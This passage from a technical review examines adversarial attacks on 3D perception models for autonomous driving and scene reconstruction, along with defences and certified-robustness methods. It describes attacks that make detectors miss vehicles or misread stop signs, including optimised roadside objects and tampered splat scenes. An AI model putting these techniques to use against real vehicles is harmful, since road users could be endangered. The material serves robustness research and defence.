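| PillarNeSt (pillars, newer) | 20.2% | 32.2% | 24.6% | 8.0% | 0.0% |

Shifting points hurt detection of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists more than detection of cars, with drops of 85.8% for CenterPoint and 81.5% for FocalFormer3D. Most errors were missed objects rather than false detections. Objects within 20 m of the car were no less vulnerable to shifted points or the feature attack than distant ones, even though they have the most points.

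Some of the damage doesn't show up in AP. For objects the detectors still found, the attacks disturbed the boxes' orientation more than their size or position. Under deletion, FocalFormer3D missed relatively few objects but turned many of its boxes the wrong way. A planning system uses a car's orientation to predict where it will go next, so a wrongly oriented box can still lead to a dangerous decision.

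Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that recent detectors are as vulnerable as their predecessors, but their car results on nuScenes don't fully support this. Under the attack that hurts each detector most, the drop is 65.5% for the older voxel detector and 38.9% for the newer one. For the pillar detectors, it is 85.4% and 32.2%. For pedestrians and riders, however, the worst drop barely changes between the voxel detectors (85.8% to 81.5%) and grows between the pillar detectors (36.5% to 54.8%). On Waymo, shifting points reduces car AP by 91.0% for CenterPoint and 88.5% for FocalFormer3D. The newer detectors are clearly still vulnerable, but one pair per family is too few to show whether they are more robust than the older ones.

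Chandorkar and colleagues tested each detector with at least one attack they expected to be effective against it, such as adding points for pillar-based detectors and shifting points for voxel-based ones. This gives every detector a hard test, but if voxel-based detectors fail under one attack and pillar-based detectors under another, the difference may reflect the choice of attacks as much as the detectors' designs.

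PointPillars, for example, lost only 10.0% to shifted points here, and Chandorkar and colleagues present pillars as robust to such changes. But PGD at 10 cm left it with 7.3% of its score in the study by Zhang, Hou and Yuan, and with 10.6% in *LiDAR-SHIELD*. The two studies ran PGD with the same number of steps and the same step size, so the second is mainly a replication. On Waymo, Chandorkar and colleagues measured a drop of 9.4% for cars, whereas Zhang, Hou and Yuan had cut the mAP of PointPillars from 57.0 to 27.9 with a single 10 cm gradient step. Budgets and object classes differ, but the more likely explanation is that the attack used by Chandorkar and colleagues is poorly suited to pillars. By contrast, CenterPoint, a voxel detector, lost 65.5% and 91.0% to shifted points, which is further reason to doubt the high scores under PGD.

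The two studies also disagree about whether denser scans make detectors more robust. Zhang, Hou and Yuan found detectors more robust on Waymo than on KITTI (PDV kept 84.4% on Waymo and 61.6% on KITTI), and attribute this to Waymo's higher resolution. Chandorkar and colleagues found CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D less robust on Waymo than on the sparser nuScenes, and argue that dense scans give an attacker more points to exploit. Both comparisons change the sensor, scenes and trained model together. Thinning out the scans of one dataset and retraining the same detector would isolate the effect of density.

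Black-box attacks can weaken LiDAR detectors, although Chandorkar and colleagues inferred general robustness to them from LiDAttack's near-zero effect. Transferred examples had already shown this vulnerability, and *LiDAR-SHIELD* provides further evidence. In that paper, a version of LiDAttack reduced SECOND from 70.4 to 52.5 mAP on KITTI by adding 20 points near each target, using up to 1,000 queries to choose their positions.

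*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader sample of nine detectors on Waymo scans with simulated sensor spoofing, and the results for newer designs were more mixed. Detectors with better clean scores were less vulnerable to removal attacks but more vulnerable to injection. In the widest removal attack, PTT, which had the best clean score, missed 50% of the hidden vehicles, compared with 77% for CenterPoint. In the hardest injection test, PTT accepted 50% of the fake vehicles, compared with 32% for CenterPoint. The researchers suspect a common training technique that pastes copied objects into other scenes, which could teach a detector to accept inserted shapes.

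### Segmenting LiDAR scans

LiDAR segmentation labels every point in a scan as road, car, building and so on. Many models first turn the scan into a range image, a panorama with one row per laser beam and a distance at each pixel. PGD can change these distances as it would change brightness in a photo, without moving anything across a voxel boundary.

Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, compared attacks on the points with attacks on the range image. The model, LENet, had a clean mIoU of 52.7% on the SemanticPOSS campus scans. Shifting points in 3D before they were projected into the range image reduced this to 44.4%, and changing the range image directly reduced it to 36.5%. They attribute the difference to rounding and distortion during projection, which weaken the 3D attack. The direct attack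 requires altering the data after projection, which takes more access to the vehicle than altering the scene.

The size of these attacks is unclear. The formula in the 2025 paper limits the change at each pixel to ε, with ε set to 3, 6 or 9. *LiDAR-SHIELD*, from the same group, reports identical scores for the same values on the driving dataset SemanticKITTI but describes ε as a limit on the L2 norm of the whole image. A SemanticKITTI range image has 64 by 1,024 pixels, so an L2 norm of 6 spread evenly would change each pixel by only 0.023. Whichever limit applies, three models lost almost the same share of their mIoU at ε = 6: LENet fell from 64.7% to 46.9%, CENet from 61.7% to 44.3% and FIDNet from 60.8% to 44.1%.

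These white-box results probably understate the models' vulnerability. With a per-pixel limit of 0.3, PGD reduced LENet's mIoU on SemanticKITTI to 38.3%. Square Attack, which changes random squares of the image and needs no gradient, reduced it to 19.5% at the same limit. The PGD settings may partly explain this. Each of the 40 steps was one fortieth of the limit, so a pixel could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. Larger steps and the segmentation losses that SEA uses for photographs should make the attack stronger.

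The 2025 paper also proposes a defence, DU-AP, which cleans the range image before segmentation. Each of its five rounds smooths differences between neighbouring pixels while keeping the result close to the received image, and also applies a small denoising network. DU-AP has 0.05 million parameters, against LENet's 4 million. The table gives LENet's mIoU at ε = 6. The adversarial retraining follows *Towards Improving the Anti-attack Capability of the RangeNet++* (Zhou, Lei and colleagues, 2022). ATOP is a much larger cleaning network designed for photographs.

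| Defence | SemanticKITTI | SemanticPOSS |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.7% | 52.7% |
| Attack, no defence | 46.9% | 36.5% |
| Adversarial retraining | 55.7% | 43.1% |
| ATOP | 57.4% | 44.5% |
| DU-AP | 59.3% | 46.0% |

DU-AP leads on average but is weaker on cars. On SemanticPOSS, the attack cut the overlap score for cars from 78.7% to 41.7%. DU-AP restored it to 54.7%, while adversarial retraining reached 67.1%. The paper reports no attack that took DU-AP into account. DU-AP consists of a few differentiable steps, so an attacker could run PGD through the whole pipeline. This method has broken similar cleaning defences for point cloud classifiers.

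Newer attacks have no perturbation budget. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) uses the gradient of the segmentation loss to steer a diffusion model toward range images that the segmentation model mislabels. These images have no original scan to compare against, so the test's validity depends on whether the intended labels fit the generated scene. *Adversarial Attacks Against LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* attacks segmentation models with physical objects such as cardboard and road signs, and reports success rates above 90%.

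### Segmenting rooms

Indoor scans usually include a colour for every point, so an attacker can alter colours as well as coordinates. Nobody had systematically analysed the robustness of point cloud segmentation models when Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) began their comparative study, *On Adversarial Robustness of Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation*. *Explaining 3D Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation Models Through Adversarial Attacks* later found that an attacker had to change coordinates considerably more than colours to make most architectures mislabel a chosen class. The models were most sensitive to the green channel and least sensitive to red.

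Colours and coordinates have no common scale, so the comparison depends on how the researchers normalised each. Colour should also be easier to attack with gradients. Moving a point can change its voxel and its neighbours, which the gradient does not capture, while changing its colour affects neither. Some of the apparent robustness of coordinates may therefore come from the same fault that produced SECOND's 103.2%.

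Transfer between indoor models was low to moderate for both kinds of change. An attacker with access to the training data can also alter the scans a model learns from. *Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for 3D Point Cloud Segmentation* (2025) considers a model that learns from adversarially altered, labelled scans of one environment and adapts to unlabelled scans of another. The defences for point cloud classifiers weren't designed for this case, because they clean or resist scans that arrive after training.

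## 3D models that take images as input

Many driving systems detect objects in 3D from cameras alone, without a point cloud, and other systems reconstruct a 3D scene from a few photographs. An attacker changes pixels, so PGD and the 8/255 budget apply as they do to a classifier, and there are no points crossing voxel boundaries to disrupt the gradient. The errors, however, are geometric. For example, a detector may recognise a car correctly but place it ten metres too far away.

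### From six cameras to one map

A pixel shows the direction of an object but not its distance. Monocular detectors such as FCOS3D and PGD-Det (named after "probabilistic and geometric depth", not the PGD attack) estimate distance from each image separately. The cars that recorded the nuScenes dataset had six cameras each, and newer detectors combine images from multiple cameras into a bird's-eye view, a map of features seen from above.

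BEVDet and BEVDepth build this map by predicting depth. If the network gives a pixel a 70% chance of lying 20 m away and a 30% chance of lying 30 m away, it adds 70% of the pixel's features to the map cell at 20 m and 30% to the cell at 30 m. If an attack swaps these probabilities for an object's pixels, most of the object's features end up 10 m farther away on the map. BEVDepth also trains on LiDAR depths, which makes its depth estimates more accurate.

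DETR3D, PETR and BEVFormer don't predict depth. DETR3D starts from a set of guessed 3D positions, projects each one into the camera images, and uses the image features there to correct the guess. BEVFormer does something similar for every cell of a map and reuses the map from earlier frames. PETR adds 3D position information to the image features.

### Are depth-free designs more robust?

Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, attacked all of these designs on nuScenes. Their PGD attacks had a budget of 5, apparently on the 0–255 scale, and targeted either the class or the box's position, orientation and velocity. The table gives mAP under attack as an average over runs of 1 to 50 steps. The drops are approximate because the clean scores come from the full validation set and the attacked scores from a small subset.

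| Detector | Design | No attack | Class attack | Location attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | monocular | 32.1 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| PGD-Det | monocular | 33.6 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| BEVDet, ResNet-101 | predicted depth | 30.2 | 5.6 | 10.6 |
| BEVDepth, ResNet-101 | predicted depth | 33.8 | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| DETR3D | depth-free | 34.7 | 8.0 | 14.5 |
| PETR, ResNet-50 | depth-free | 31.7 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| BEVFormer-Base, single frame | depth-free | 34.6 | 6.2 | 8.9 |

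The monocular detectors are weakest against the location attack, and the others are weakest against the class attack. An attacker would choose the more damaging attack for each detector, which leaves every detector scoring between 5.2 and 8.0. The designs therefore differ much less than when they all face the same attack.

Xie and colleagues conclude that accurate depth helps and that depth-free designs have the potential to be more robust still. They rely mainly on the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mAP with five average errors $e_k$, for position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as whether a car is parked:

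$$\mathrm{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\mathrm{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1,e_k)\big)\Big]$$

The error terms in NDS cover only the objects that the detector still finds. Under AutoPGD, a stronger attack, DETR3D had an mAP of 5.2 and an NDS of 13.7. About 11 of the NDS points came from its reasonably accurate descriptions of the few objects it still detected. NDS can therefore overstate the performance of a detector that misses nearly every object.

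DETR3D, a depth-free model, had an average NDS of 17.6 over the four white-box pixel and patch attacks, compared with 14.9 for BEVDepth with a ResNet-50. But PETR, also depth-free, averaged only 11.9 with the same backbone. DETR3D also used larger images than BEVDepth, at 1,600 by 900 pixels compared with about 704 by 256.

The PGD settings are another reason for doubt. As in the tests of LENet, the steps were too small. At 0.1 each, even 50 steps could barely use up the perturbation budget. AutoPGD started with a step size of 1 and needed only ten steps. It reduced PGD-Det to 5.4 mAP, DETR3D to 5.2, FCOS3D to 5.1, BEVDet to 2.0 and PETR to 0.9. DETR3D's lead over the monocular detectors disappeared, and PETR did worse than the depth-based BEVDet.

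### Patches that stay on the car

A patch on a real car appears at different angles in two neighbouring cameras and stays on the car from frame to frame. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reproduced this digitally in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* by fixing each patch to a 3D position on the object and using the camera calibration to draw it into every image with the right perspective.

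One test optimised patches frame by frame for objects visible to two cameras. In the other, each object's patch had to stay the same for a whole scene. The table gives mAP under patches 5% of the object's size and under 10-step PGD on the images. The last two detectors also use LiDAR.

| Detector | No attack | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Two-camera objects, before and after | Same patch all scene |
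|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 29.8 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 21.3 / 12.9 | 11.9 |
| BEVDet | 29.2 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 19.4 / 3.3 | 3.8 |
| BEVDepth | 33.2 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 23.5 / 4.4 | 6.3 |
| DETR3D | 34.7 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 27.3 / 3.5 | 16.3 |
| BEVFormer | 37.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 29.0 / 4.1 | 18.8 |
| TransFusion | 67.2 | 48.7 | 28.3 | 58.4 / 52.6 | 61.9 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 30.7 | 7.5 | 58.3 / 36.4 | 54.9 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that bird's-eye-view models are more vulnerable than others, whereas Xie and colleagues found them more resistant to location attacks. These findings conflict less than they appear to. Zhu and colleagues attacked the whole training loss, which includes the class, and monocular detectors also did best when Xie and colleagues attacked the class. The studies also group the models differently, since only Xie and colleagues count DETR3D as a bird's-eye-view model.

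Whether depth-free designs are more robust under PGD again depends on the metric. At 1/255, DETR3D has a lower mAP than BEVDepth (1.8 vs. 3.7) but a higher NDS (15.9 vs. 7.0). The clearest evidence for depth-free designs is that DETR3D and BEVFormer keep far more mAP than the depth-based models against patches that stay the same throughout a scene. Image size explains only part of this gap, because retraining BEVDet on larger images raised its NDS in this test from 12.7 to 18.9, still well below DETR3D's 28.3.

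Zhu and colleagues blame redundant features in the map. PGD disturbed the backbone features of DETR3D and BEVFormer almost equally, but in BEVFormer it also activated empty areas of the map, which produced many false detections. The evidence for this explanation comes from only one pair of models, and BEVFormer's mAP under PGD is barely below DETR3D's.

Earlier frames can protect a detector if they are clean. Xie and colleagues attacked only the current frame of BEVDepth4D, which also uses a recent frame, and it scored 21.4 NDS, compared with 14.9 for BEVDepth. When they attacked every frame, the larger BEVFormer did slightly worse with its memory (14.5) than without it (15.9), but the smaller one did better with memory (15.9) than without it (13.2). The error in the larger model's map more than doubled by the third frame and then stopped growing. Memory also helped against Zhu and colleagues'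 patches, which stay the same throughout a scene, probably because one fixed pattern must work in many frames.

### Does a second sensor help?

TransFusion and BEVFusion, both from 2022, combine cameras with LiDAR. When Zhu and colleagues attacked only the images, both kept much more of their mAP than the camera-only detectors. But with perturbations of 8/255, their mAP fell to 28.3 and 7.5, below the 35.9 that the LiDAR-only PointPillars scores on clean nuScenes scans. A fusion detector with an attacked camera can therefore do worse than a detector that uses only LiDAR. Similarly, the tracker with an event camera failed when either input was wrong.

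A detector's robustness depends heavily on how it combines the sensors. TransFusion first proposes objects from the LiDAR points alone and uses the images afterwards. BEVFusion merges features from both sensors into one map before proposing objects, so corrupted image features can hide an object or create a false one at the proposal stage. BEVFusion was more robust than TransFusion when the attack changed only the points, but more vulnerable when it changed both inputs. PGD is unreliable on detectors that group points into cells, so the point-attack results probably understate how vulnerable these detectors are.

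An attacker may not need separate access to each sensor. Researchers have optimised both the shape and the surface of an object placed on a vehicle, since the shape changes the LiDAR points and the surface changes the camera image.

### One object design for every car

The patches above require access to the target car. *SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) instead optimises a free-standing object that makes detectors miss the vehicles beside it. The object starts as a grey cylinder, 2 m tall and 0.6 m across. PGD's pixel budget doesn't apply, so the attacker may choose any colours, but may move each point of the surface by at most 0.1 m.

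A differentiable renderer draws the object into all six camera views, so gradients pass from the detector back to the object's shape and colours. The loss lowers the detector's confidence in nearby vehicles, shifts their predicted boxes, and makes the bird's-eye-view features differ from those of the clean scene. Li and colleagues optimised one design on 28,130 nuScenes frames and tested it on 6,019 others. They placed up to 15 copies per image, each 0.1 m from a vehicle's rear corner, and made cars in front of a copy hide it.

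| Detector | mAP, no object | Plain cylinder | Adversarial object | Vehicles newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 30.9 | 27.5 | 16.0 | 51.5% |
| BEVDet4D (uses an earlier frame) | 31.4 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 50.1% |
| BEVFormer | 37.0 | 35.2 | 21.0 | 32.2% |

The last column shows how many vehicles the detector found beside a plain cylinder but missed beside the adversarial one, at a 50% overlap threshold. The plain cylinder is a control, like a plain grey patch in a patch test. Without realistic occlusion, BEVDet's figure would have been 65.7%.

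The attack's effect comes almost entirely from the object's colours. In tests without occlusion, optimising only the shape lowered BEVDet's mAP from 26.3 to 25.2, while optimising only the colours lowered it to 13.6. Adding more copies of the object strengthens the attack. One object at a random place 7 to 27 m from the camera car reduced mAP from 30.0 to 24.3, and ten reduced it from 21.5 to 3.4. The attack transfers better from BEVFormer to BEVDet than in the other direction. An object optimised against BEVFormer cut BEVDet's mAP from 26.3 to 18.6, while one optimised against BEVDet cut BEVFormer's from 34.0 to 28.3.

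Li and colleagues argue that the detectors rely too much on which objects usually appear together, and cite textures that resemble pedestrians and traffic cones as evidence. But the attack's loss directly rewards disturbing the features around the object, which could hide a car even if context played no role. Placing ordinary pedestrians and cones beside the cars would be a simple test of their explanation.

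They also tested a defence, fine-tuning BEVDet for two epochs with 10% of its training images replaced by PGD examples at 8/255. The fine-tuned model's mAP was 25.1 with a plain cylinder and 17.6 with the adversarial object. Fine-tuning reduced the share of newly missed vehicles from 51.5% to 38.0%. This was a very weak defence. Segmentation models remained vulnerable even when half of each training batch was adversarial, and here the proportion was only a tenth. The PGD images also contained small changes across the whole picture, not strongly coloured objects like the one used in the attack.

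The attack was weak too, since Li and colleagues reused the object made for the original BEVDet. The result shows that the object still works after a little adversarial training, but not how a properly trained detector would do. A better test would start from a robust backbone, train with rendered objects, and then optimise a new object against the finished detector. Apart from a small demonstration with printed objects, all of SABER's results come from digitally edited images.

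### Attacking a model that builds a scene

Scene reconstruction turns photographs into a 3D model that a computer can draw from new viewpoints. A neural radiance field (NeRF) stores the scene in a neural network, while Gaussian splatting stores it as coloured, semi-transparent blobs called splats, which can number in the millions.

Ordinary splatting fits the splats to each scene from scratch, which can take half an hour or more. Feed-forward models instead use a network to predict the splats from a few photographs in one pass. *AdvSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attacked three of these models with 50 steps of PGD at 8/255, changing two input photographs per scene. These models don't predict labels, so the attack increases the difference between each photograph and the model's rendering of the same view.

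The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of new views, in decibels, before and after the attack. At 21 dB the typical error is about 9% of the brightness range, and at 7 dB it is about 45%.

| Model | RE10K scenes | DL3DV scenes |
|---|---|---|
| DepthSplat (needs camera positions) | 21.1 / 6.8 | 22.2 / 6.5 |
| NoPoSplat | 22.5 / 8.8 | 21.9 / 11.4 |
| AnySplat | 18.9 / 10.2 | 19.3 / 14.4 |

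NoPoSplat and AnySplat work without known camera positions, and the attack can shift their whole coordinate system. The rendering then shows the scene from the wrong viewpoint. PSNR can't distinguish this error from a ruined scene, and it can also rise even when the reconstruction hasn't improved. On one RE10K scene, raising a black-box attack's budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised PSNR from 4.4 to 7.2, because the renderings turned almost white and the real scene contained many pale areas.

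Adversarial examples made on one model lowered another's PSNR by only 0.1 to 1.1 dB. Transfer appears more harmful when measured by LPIPS, a measure of visible difference. Examples made on NoPoSplat raised DepthSplat's LPIPS from 0.228 to 0.406, about half the increase from a direct attack. Some of that increase may come from DepthSplat faithfully reproducing the noise in its input.

Qiao and colleagues also propose two query-based attacks. To make the search easier, both attacks search only 9 of the 64 components in each 8-by-8 block of pixels, the ones that represent coarse patterns. Even so, their settings of 10,000 rounds with 40 samples each imply about 400,000 queries per scene for one version and 800,000 for the other, which a commercial service would probably notice. All of these tests were digital.

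### Tampering with a finished scene

People also share finished splat scenes, which others use to test or train robots and vehicles. *ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) alters such a scene so that an object looks normal from most directions but different from a few. The attack uses the fact that a splat's colour can vary smoothly with viewing direction, which is meant to imitate reflections. The attacker renders about 25 views from the chosen directions, has an image generator repaint the object in them, and refits the scene to the repainted views while keeping the other views unchanged.

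Hull and colleagues tested repainted objects on six detectors, including YOLO versions, Faster R-CNN and DETR. A car painted to look like grass from above went undetected in 65.4% of the views where the detectors had found it before, and one painted to look like road went undetected in 50.7%. A stop sign repainted as a clock fooled the detectors in 58.6% of views, and one repainted as a football did so in 40.3%. They tested only rendered scenes and left printed objects to future work.

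Unlike a typical adversarial example, the repainted view shows grass where the car was, so a person might miss the car too. The attack corrupts the data rather than exploiting a weakness in the detector, which explains why it works on so many detectors without access to them. It also doesn't depend much on direction-dependent colour. With one fixed colour per splat, the grass attack was about as strong from above, probably because the car's roof is hardly visible from the ground.

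Attacks on radiance fields usually begin with the photographs used to train them. Hull and colleagues describe methods that alter these photographs so that the resulting scene fools a classifier, has a distorted shape, or shows a hidden picture from one angle.

### Filtering the photographs

Poison-Splat, a 2024 attack, adds fine noise to photographs so that ordinary splatting needs far more splats, time and memory. Adversarial training doesn't directly apply, because each scene is fitted from scratch, so there is no trained network to make robust in advance. *DefenseSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore filters the photographs. It uses a wavelet transform to separate each image into a coarse version and three layers of fine detail, then deletes the fine detail. It also penalises long, thin splats, which tend to reproduce the attacker's patterns.

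| Mip-NeRF 360 scenes | Splats | Fitting time | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 2.62 million | 38 min | 29.1 |
| Clean, with defence | 1.79 million | 32 min | 28.8 |
| Attacked at 16/255 | 5.91 million | 61 min | 25.2 |
| Attacked, with defence | 2.16 million | 34 min | 27.5 |

On the Tanks and Temples dataset, the defence raised PSNR from 15.6 to 19.4 dB under an attack at 64/255, but the images were still poor. When Hull and colleagues reimplemented the filter and tested it against ComplicitSplat, it recovered only 6.1% of the lost detections. This is expected, because ComplicitSplat repaints whole surfaces.

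Qiao and colleagues also report success against an "adaptive attack", but its designers were trying to make the poisoned images resemble the clean ones, not to beat this filter. Even against this attack, the defence mainly reduced computation. For a chair, it cut the number of splats from about 890,000 to 201,000 but raised image quality (PSNR) only from 30.1 to 30.3, compared with 39.1 without an attack.

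An attacker who knew about the filter would alter the coarse patterns it keeps. The query-based attacks in *AdvSplat*, from the same group, already search for such changes, but they target feed-forward models, and neither paper tests the filter against these attacks. Feed-forward models do have a trained network, so they could be adversarially trained, but *AdvSplat* tests no defence.

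## Proving that a prediction cannot be changed

Every robust accuracy reported so far is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might lower it. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because it counts only the predictions that are correct and have a certificate. Gradient masking can't inflate it, since a proof doesn't depend on any attack.

### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing, in the form that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues gave it in 2019, works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the input, classifies the result, repeats this many times and returns the most common class. Let $p_A$ be the share of all possible noisy copies that get this class. The vote can't change as long as the L2 norm of the attacker's change stays below

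$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into a number of standard deviations (0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90%). *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, rates this approach as the best performing of several ways to get a radius from noisy votes.

The proof works because the attacker can only shift the centre of the noise. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) gives the worst case, in which the class still gets a share of at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$ after a change of size $d$.

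Suppose σ is 0.25 and the model classifies 900 of 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph as "cat". The true share could be a little lower, so the method uses a lower confidence bound, which is about 87% with a 0.1% risk of error. The radius is then about 0.28. After a change of size 0.1, the share for "cat" is still at least 76%, and at 0.28 it could drop to 50%.

More noise increases σ but makes the picture harder to recognise, which lowers $p_A$. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the confidence bound is only 0.993, and the radius can't exceed 0.62. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network, so a user has to run the network on many copies for every prediction.

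### Two million votes at once

A Cityscapes street scene has 1,024 by 2,048 pixels. If each pixel's certificate has a 0.1% risk of being false, a single image could contain about 2,100 false certificates. To keep the risk of any error in the image at 0.1%, the simplest correction limits each pixel's risk to about one in two billion. Noise also keeps changing the label at the edges of objects. A certificate for the whole image is only as strong as the one for its weakest pixel, and that pixel often cannot be certified.

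*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) solves both problems with a method called SegCertify. It sets a threshold τ in advance, say 75%, and tests for each pixel whether the share of the leading class exceeds it. If it can't prove this from the votes, it abstains on that pixel. All the other pixels get the same radius, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, which is 0.17 for σ = 0.25 and τ = 75%.

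Testing against a fixed threshold takes few copies. If the true share were only 75%, all 100 copies would agree about 3 times in 10 trillion, far below one in two billion. A pixel passes even the simplest correction if at least 98 of its 100 votes agree. Fischer and colleagues use the Holm correction, which is slightly more lenient. A threshold of 95% gives a larger radius, but all 100 votes would then agree by chance 0.6% of the time, so the researchers used 500 copies.

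The table gives results for 100 images from each dataset. The accuracies in the rows with a radius are certified.

| Dataset and method | Radius (L2) | Pixel accuracy | Abstains | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, ordinary model | – | 97% | – | 0.5 s |
| Cityscapes, 100 copies | 0.17 | 88% | 11% | 93 s |
| Cityscapes, 500 copies, quarter scale | 0.82 | 77% | 20% | 230 s |
| Pascal Context, ordinary model | – | 77% | – | 0.2 s |
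| Pascal Context, 100 copies | 0.17 | 55% | 22% | 19 s |

Shrinking the noisy image before segmenting it averages out some of the noise, so the quarter-scale model works with a larger σ. At full scale, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 cut certified accuracy on Cityscapes from 88% to 34%.

SegCertify's mIoU on Cityscapes was 59%, compared with 81% for the ordinary model, but this figure is not a lower bound on its mIoU under attack. An attacker can still change the pixels on which the method abstains, and each one that is wrongly labeled "pedestrian" lowers the overlap score for that class.

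### A certificate from a single pass

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, avoid the noisy copies by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, as LipSSD does for most of a detector. They constrain the whole segmentation network, so they can also prove a guarantee. If the constant is $L$, an attack of size ε can change all the output scores together by at most $L\varepsilon$. A correct pixel whose top score leads the next by $M$ therefore costs the attacker at least $r = M/(\sqrt{2}L)$, and the attacker can flip a set of pixels only if

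$$\sum r^2 \le \varepsilon^2$$

Suppose three pixels have $r$ = 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08, and ε is 0.1. The attacker could change any one of them alone. The two smallest values of $r^2$ add up to 0.0085, which is within the limit of ε² = 0.01, but all three add up to 0.0149. At least one pixel therefore stays correct, although we can't tell which. Sorting the pixels by $r$ and adding up $r^2$ until the next pixel would push the total over ε² gives the worst possible accuracy for the image.

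On Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, Massena and colleagues' network had a certified accuracy of 81.8% at ε = 0.1 and 77.3% at ε = 0.17. SegCertify's best results were 83.1% and 84.8%. The second is higher only because that run used more noisy copies of each image. A certificate for 0.17 also covers 0.1, so the 84.8% applies at both radii, and SegCertify is ahead by 3 points at the smaller radius and 7.5 at the larger. But SegCertify took about 60 seconds per image and the network took about 0.1 seconds, so only the network could keep up with a camera.

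The guarantee can be weak for a small object even when the guaranteed pixel accuracy is high. Massena and colleagues also trained a network to find polyps in images from inside the bowel. They could guarantee only that it would miss at most 61% of polyp pixels at ε = 0.1 and at most 87% at ε = 0.3. The actual share missed under attack may be much smaller, because the bound assumes that an attacker can produce any change in the output scores that the Lipschitz constant allows.

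Other approaches are slower or limited to small networks. A method from Jan Schuchardt and colleagues that uses the local structure of segmentation took 1,204 seconds per Cityscapes image, according to Massena and colleagues. In the field's main competitions, formal verification, which tracks every possible value through the network, has handled only segmentation networks with under a million parameters. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) offers another probabilistic method and compares it with smoothing on Cityscapes, though the two methods give slightly different kinds of guarantee.

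### Boxes and patches

A detector's box coordinates are numbers rather than labels, so they can't be chosen by majority vote. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues (2020) use median smoothing instead, which runs the detector on many noisy copies of the image, sorts the boxes so that the same object has the same place in each list, and reports the median of each coordinate. An average would be a poor choice because one badly misplaced box can move it a long way.

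The shift argument for votes also works for percentiles. After a change of size ε, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the coordinates from the unattacked image:

$$\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)$$

With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, these are the 34th and 66th percentiles. If both lie within 5 pixels of the median for every edge of a 100-by-100-pixel box, the attacked box still overlaps the original by at least 81%. At ε = 0.5, the range runs from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. If the detector misses the object in just a few per cent of the noisy copies, there is no useful bound because some of the coordinates in that range don't exist.

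Median smoothing covers classes as well as coordinates, but Lébé and colleagues consider it hard to use where a detector must respond quickly. They also describe a formal method that bounds the worst-case overlap for single-object detectors, but say such methods don't yet work for large detectors and datasets.

An L2 certificate offers little protection against a patch, which can change a small region completely. DetectorGuard, which Chong Xiang and Prateek Mittal introduced in 2021, defends against patches that hide objects. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a classifier whose features each depend on only a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few of them. The classifier marks where it finds signs of an object, and the system raises an alarm if the detector has no box there. For some objects, checking every allowed patch position proves that an attacker can't hide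 them without triggering the alarm. An attacker can still trigger it on purpose, and the guarantee doesn't cover patches that make the detector report nonexistent objects or mislabel real ones.

### Counting altered points

Gaussian smoothing also works on point clouds if the attacker only shifts points, because the noise can be added to their coordinates. It can't cover added or deleted points, because the proof requires the original and altered inputs to be the same size.

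Liu, Jia and Gong (2021), in *PointGuard*, vote over random subsets instead. Their method draws $k$ of the cloud's $n$ points, classifies this small cloud and repeats the process 10,000 times. If an attacker modifies $r$ points, most small subsets contain none of them. At worst, the attacker moves every affected vote from the leading class to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if

$$1 - \binom{n-r}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \;<\; \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2}$$

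where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the vote shares of the top two classes.

For a cloud of $n$ = 2,048 points with $r$ = 30 modified, about 79% of subsets of $k$ = 16 points contain no modified points. The leading class then needs a lead of 42 percentage points, for example 72% to 28%. Subsets of 256 points would represent the shape much better, but only 2% of them would be clean. With 16-point subsets, PointGuard had a certified accuracy on ModelNet40 of 69.7% for 30 modified points, and of 73.4%, 64.3% and 53.5% for 50, 100 and 150 deleted points. The accuracy of DUP-Net, an empirical defence, under one particular deletion attack was only about 3 to 4 percentage points higher than PointGuard's certified accuracy for deletion.

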